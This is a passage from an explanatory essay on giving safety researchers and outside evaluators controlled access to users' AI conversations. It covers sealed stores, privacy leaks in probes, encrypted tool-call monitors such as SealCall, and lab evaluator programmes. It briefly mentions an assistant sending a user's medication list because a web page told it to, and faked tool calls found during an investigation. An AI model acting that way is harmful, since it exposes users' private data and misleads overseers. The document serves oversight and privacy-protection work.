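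1. **Purpose.** The researcher writes down the question, the conversations needed, the planned analysis and an end date. "Find out why the assistant sends medication lists to this address" is specific enough. "Improve safety" would justify opening anything.
2. **Two approvals.** The head of the safety team decides whether the question matters and whether invented data would answer it. A privacy officer from a different department decides whether 240 conversations are too many. If both reported to the same manager, one person could in effect approve the request alone.
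3. **Release of keys.** The operator and the independent custodian, who each hold a share of every record key, release their shares for these 240 records. The shares go directly to a closed computer system, so the researcher never has a key.
4. **Analysis.** The closed system has no internet connection, and nobody can copy files out of it. The software decrypts the text, runs the old model version and computes the hidden states that the researcher asked for.
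5. **Checking the results.** Someone outside the project examines anything the researcher wants to take out.
6. **Deletion.** At the end date the system deletes its copies of the text, the hidden states and the keys.

The operator records each stage in the same hash chain that holds the users' entries. The researcher's request might leave these three, with shortened hashes:

| Entry | Time | Event | What it records |
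|---|---|---|---|
| 61,907 | 21 October 2026, 10:40 | Store opened | Purpose, both approvers, 240 records, list of records b72e…90fd |
| 64,120 | 29 October 2026, 15:05 | Results released | One probe and one report, 4d18…a6c3; name of the checker |
| 65,388 | 4 November 2026, 17:30 | Working copies deleted | Text, hidden states and keys for entry 61,907 |

The log contains only the root of a Merkle tree built from the list of records, with a salt for each item. If the log named the records, a reader could see which users' assistants had contacted the website. When the woman asks whether anyone has read her conversation, the operator can show her that it was on the list without showing her the other 239 records.

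Dong and colleagues' auditor relies on taking hidden states away, which the closed system prevents. Inside the system, hidden states add little risk if the researcher already has permission to read the text. If the researcher only needs to train a probe, the system can run the training program without displaying the hidden states or the text.

Checking the results is hard because reports that look harmless separately can reveal someone's information when compared. Suppose the researcher reports on Monday that 12 of 200 users mentioned HIV. One user then withdraws, and the researcher corrects the figure to 11 of 199 on Thursday. A colleague who knows who withdrew can compare the two figures and learn that she mentioned HIV.

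A probe can leak in a similar way. One common method sets its weights to the average hidden state of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. If the positive group contains only one person, anyone who can estimate the negative average from ordinary text can add it to the weights and get that person's average hidden state. Requiring a minimum number of people in each group reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

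### What health research has learned

Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, and one case shows the risk of releasing records without a closed system. In 2016, Australia's health department published billing records covering about a tenth of the population, with names removed and identity numbers encrypted. Researchers at the University of Melbourne broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers within weeks. They later showed that anyone who knew a few facts about a patient, such as the dates of an operation or a birth, could find that patient's whole record. The department had withdrawn the dataset by then, but it couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded.

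Many countries now let researchers analyse data where it is held instead of sending them copies. In the UK, research centres often judge a request by the "Five Safes", which cover the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs. OpenSAFELY, a system that the University of Oxford and its partners built in 2020, restricts access further. Researchers write their analysis programs using made-up records, then submit them to run where the real patient records are stored. Staff check the results before releasing them, and the system publishes the programs and a record of each run. In an early study of COVID-19 deaths, researchers analysed data on 17 million adults without direct access to individual records.

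An operator could run most probe research this way. The researcher would develop the training program on public conversations and send it to the closed system. This approach wouldn't work for the medication lists, at least at first. Nobody can write a program to find a cause they haven't yet thought of, so somebody has to read some of the conversations.

A secure system also doesn't make an excessive request acceptable. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving DeepMind, an AI company, about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app that detects kidney injury. The regulator didn't accept that a safety test needed that many records. The privacy officer in the example above likewise has to ask whether all 240 conversations are needed.

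A newer risk is that an attacker may be able to work out from a trained model who was in its training data. Staff at research centres know how to check a table for small groups, but they can't inspect thousands of weights by eye. GRAIMATTER, a UK project on this problem, recommended in 2022 that centres test models for leaks before releasing them.

### Replacing trust in people with hardware

All these procedures depend on the operator doing what it promised. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to check this with trusted hardware, which keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner.

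The chip computes a hash of the audit program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in, a step known as attestation. The operator and the auditor check that the hash matches the program they agreed on, then send in the encrypted model and test data. The chip also signs the resulting score, so a reader can confirm which program produced it. The auditor never sees the model, and the operator never sees the test questions.

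For a sealed store, the agreed program could train a probe on 10,000 conversations and release only the probe. Nobody would have to rely on the operator's claim that no employee read the conversations. But the signature shows only which program ran. If a bug in the program copies text into its output, the hardware will sign that output too.

Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. It cites BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which researchers used about $10 worth of equipment to tamper with a server's memory modules and get past the protections of AMD chips. AMD has released a fix. This kind of attack needs physical access to the server, which an operator that runs its own machines always has.

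### Checking encrypted data

Encryption can hide the data from the auditor without requiring special hardware. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, built SealCall for operators who want an outside specialist to check an AI agent's tool calls before they run. In one of their examples, an office assistant may read internal price lists but has instructions to send a customer only the public price. To judge whether an email breaks that rule, the specialist would normally need to see the instructions, the email and the price lists.

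SealCall uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The answer comes out encrypted too, and is correct once the key holder decrypts it. The check works like this:

1. Software on the user's side turns the task, the proposed call and the relevant history into one vector, *z*, and encrypts it.
2. The specialist's server compares *z* with encrypted vectors for known unsafe calls, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, by computing each product *z*·*p*ⱼ. It has no key and can't read any of them.
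3. The user's side decrypts the products and takes the highest, *s* = max *z*·*p*ⱼ.
4. If *s* reaches a set threshold, the software blocks the call. Otherwise it releases that exact call, and any change to the call means a new check.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,252 calls from public safety benchmarks, 535 of them unsafe. They also tried two standard classifiers, including logistic regression, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as the simplest probe. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe calls caught. The times are for one trained version of each method, running on a single thread of a laptop processor.

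| Method | F1 | Safe calls blocked | Time for the encrypted check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.3 seconds |

In all 760 comparisons, the encrypted check led to the same decision as an unencrypted one. Encryption makes the comparison step roughly 9,000 times slower than the unencrypted version, which takes about 19 millionths of a second. But SealCall took only 0.66 seconds per call on average, including preparation on the user's side and excluding network delays, and most people wouldn't notice that delay before an email went out.

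The accuracy of the check is a bigger problem. Logistic regression was better and faster, and SealCall's main advantage over it is identifying the known unsafe call that most resembles the new one. When Luo and colleagues set the threshold to block 10% of safe calls, SealCall blocked 15.3% of them in the test. At that setting its F1 was 0.812, compared with 0.846 for a classifier given only the tool's name. The benchmark evidently tests which tools are risky much more than whether a particular user allowed a particular action.

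Luo and colleagues tested that directly with 80 sets of four cases. Within each set the proposed call stayed the same, but the stated rules made it safe in two cases and unsafe in two. SealCall didn't get all four right in any set. For the health assistant, sending the medication list to a pharmacist could likewise be safe if the woman asked for it and unsafe if a web page told the assistant to do it.

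The encryption stops the kind of auditor Dong and colleagues describe, who would save the vectors for later, because encrypted vectors are useless without the key. It doesn't stop a dishonest specialist from returning a false score that lets a dangerous call through. A simpler alternative is for the operator to run a checker itself. On 416 of the calls, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads ordinary text scored 0.882, and SealCall scored 0.837. Luo and colleagues argue that a specialist's knowledge of new attacks, gathered from many customers, may be worth the extra cost.

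Encrypted checks suit routine monitoring, where someone has decided in advance what to compute. They can't replace research access, and neither can sending in a program, because both require researchers to know beforehand what to compute.

Another approach lets people read the reasoning, but only in pieces. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning trace into steps and sends each auditor only some of them. It keeps the steps in shared storage under content addresses and records the auditors' votes on a public blockchain. Each auditor commits to a hashed vote before anyone reveals theirs, so auditors can't copy one another. Splitting the trace protects a company's reasoning methods from competitors, which is its main purpose. It protects a patient's privacy much less, because a single step such as "the user has HIV, so check for interactions" reveals the diagnosis to whoever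 receives it. Outsiders could also test guesses about such a short step against its content address, unless the system added a salt.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to give outsiders much more access, so the rules for users' data have become more urgent. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

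Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six-person team has company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require limited redactions, and METR may object to these publicly. Anthropic plans two lower levels of access for other evaluators, and those at the lowest level will need its approval to publish.

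Reports differ on whether METR may see customers' data. NDTV says the data remains off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions it only as something Anthropic can have removed from METR's published reports. If NDTV is right, METR couldn't investigate a failure that appeared only in customers' conversations. If the limit applies only to publication, METR's staff might read the woman's conversation as long as they didn't publish it.

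OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It lists four organisations and a set of protocols, including a secure on-site environment and a process for disputes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering saved model versions, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The table shows the reported terms.

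| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control | Relevant code and datasets, saved model versions, results of training runs with available reasoning traces |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", narrower than METR had proposed |
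| Transluce, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's terms are among the most specific about data. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it makes the company look bad. Goodfire's work probably involves hidden states, since its tools analyse what happens inside a model. But these reported terms include no separate rule for users' conversations, which may matter little for tests on invented tasks but would matter if the training data included real chats.

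Companies have paid closer attention to their own secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October, said companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. An observer might also deter someone from copying users' data, but could make the evaluators or the staff they interview less candid. Evaluators have some confidentiality rules of their own. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to restricted within METR itself.

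Critics say the access OpenAI gives assessors falls short of what it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

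### Do these barriers slow down safety work?

Approval requirements slow down outside investigators, who are already short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack first had two days on site, and six in total. The team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and waiting two days for approvals would have used up a third of its time.

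Requiring researchers to state a purpose in advance can also misdirect their research. The investigators discovered the faked tool calls by following up something odd, and they couldn't have named that discovery in an access request. Researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking such open-ended questions.

The approvals apply only to users' content, so researchers don't have to wait to study invented prompts or text from internal tests that contains no outsiders' data. Stopping an attack doesn't require research access, because monitoring software can block a tool call or shut down an agent without showing anyone the conversation.

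The operator can also make the approvals less narrow. It could approve access to every run that contacted a certain server, instead of approving conversations one by one. It could accept "read these 300 conversations and look for anything unexpected" as a purpose, since the limits on numbers, people and time would still apply. Outside evaluators could get their approvals before they arrive.

In an emergency, two people on call could open the store immediately, with a full review the next day. This keeps the delay to minutes, but staff under pressure may start to describe every request as an emergency. The operator could see how often that happens from the access entries in the log, and should give those figures to the custodian, who can refuse to release any more key shares.
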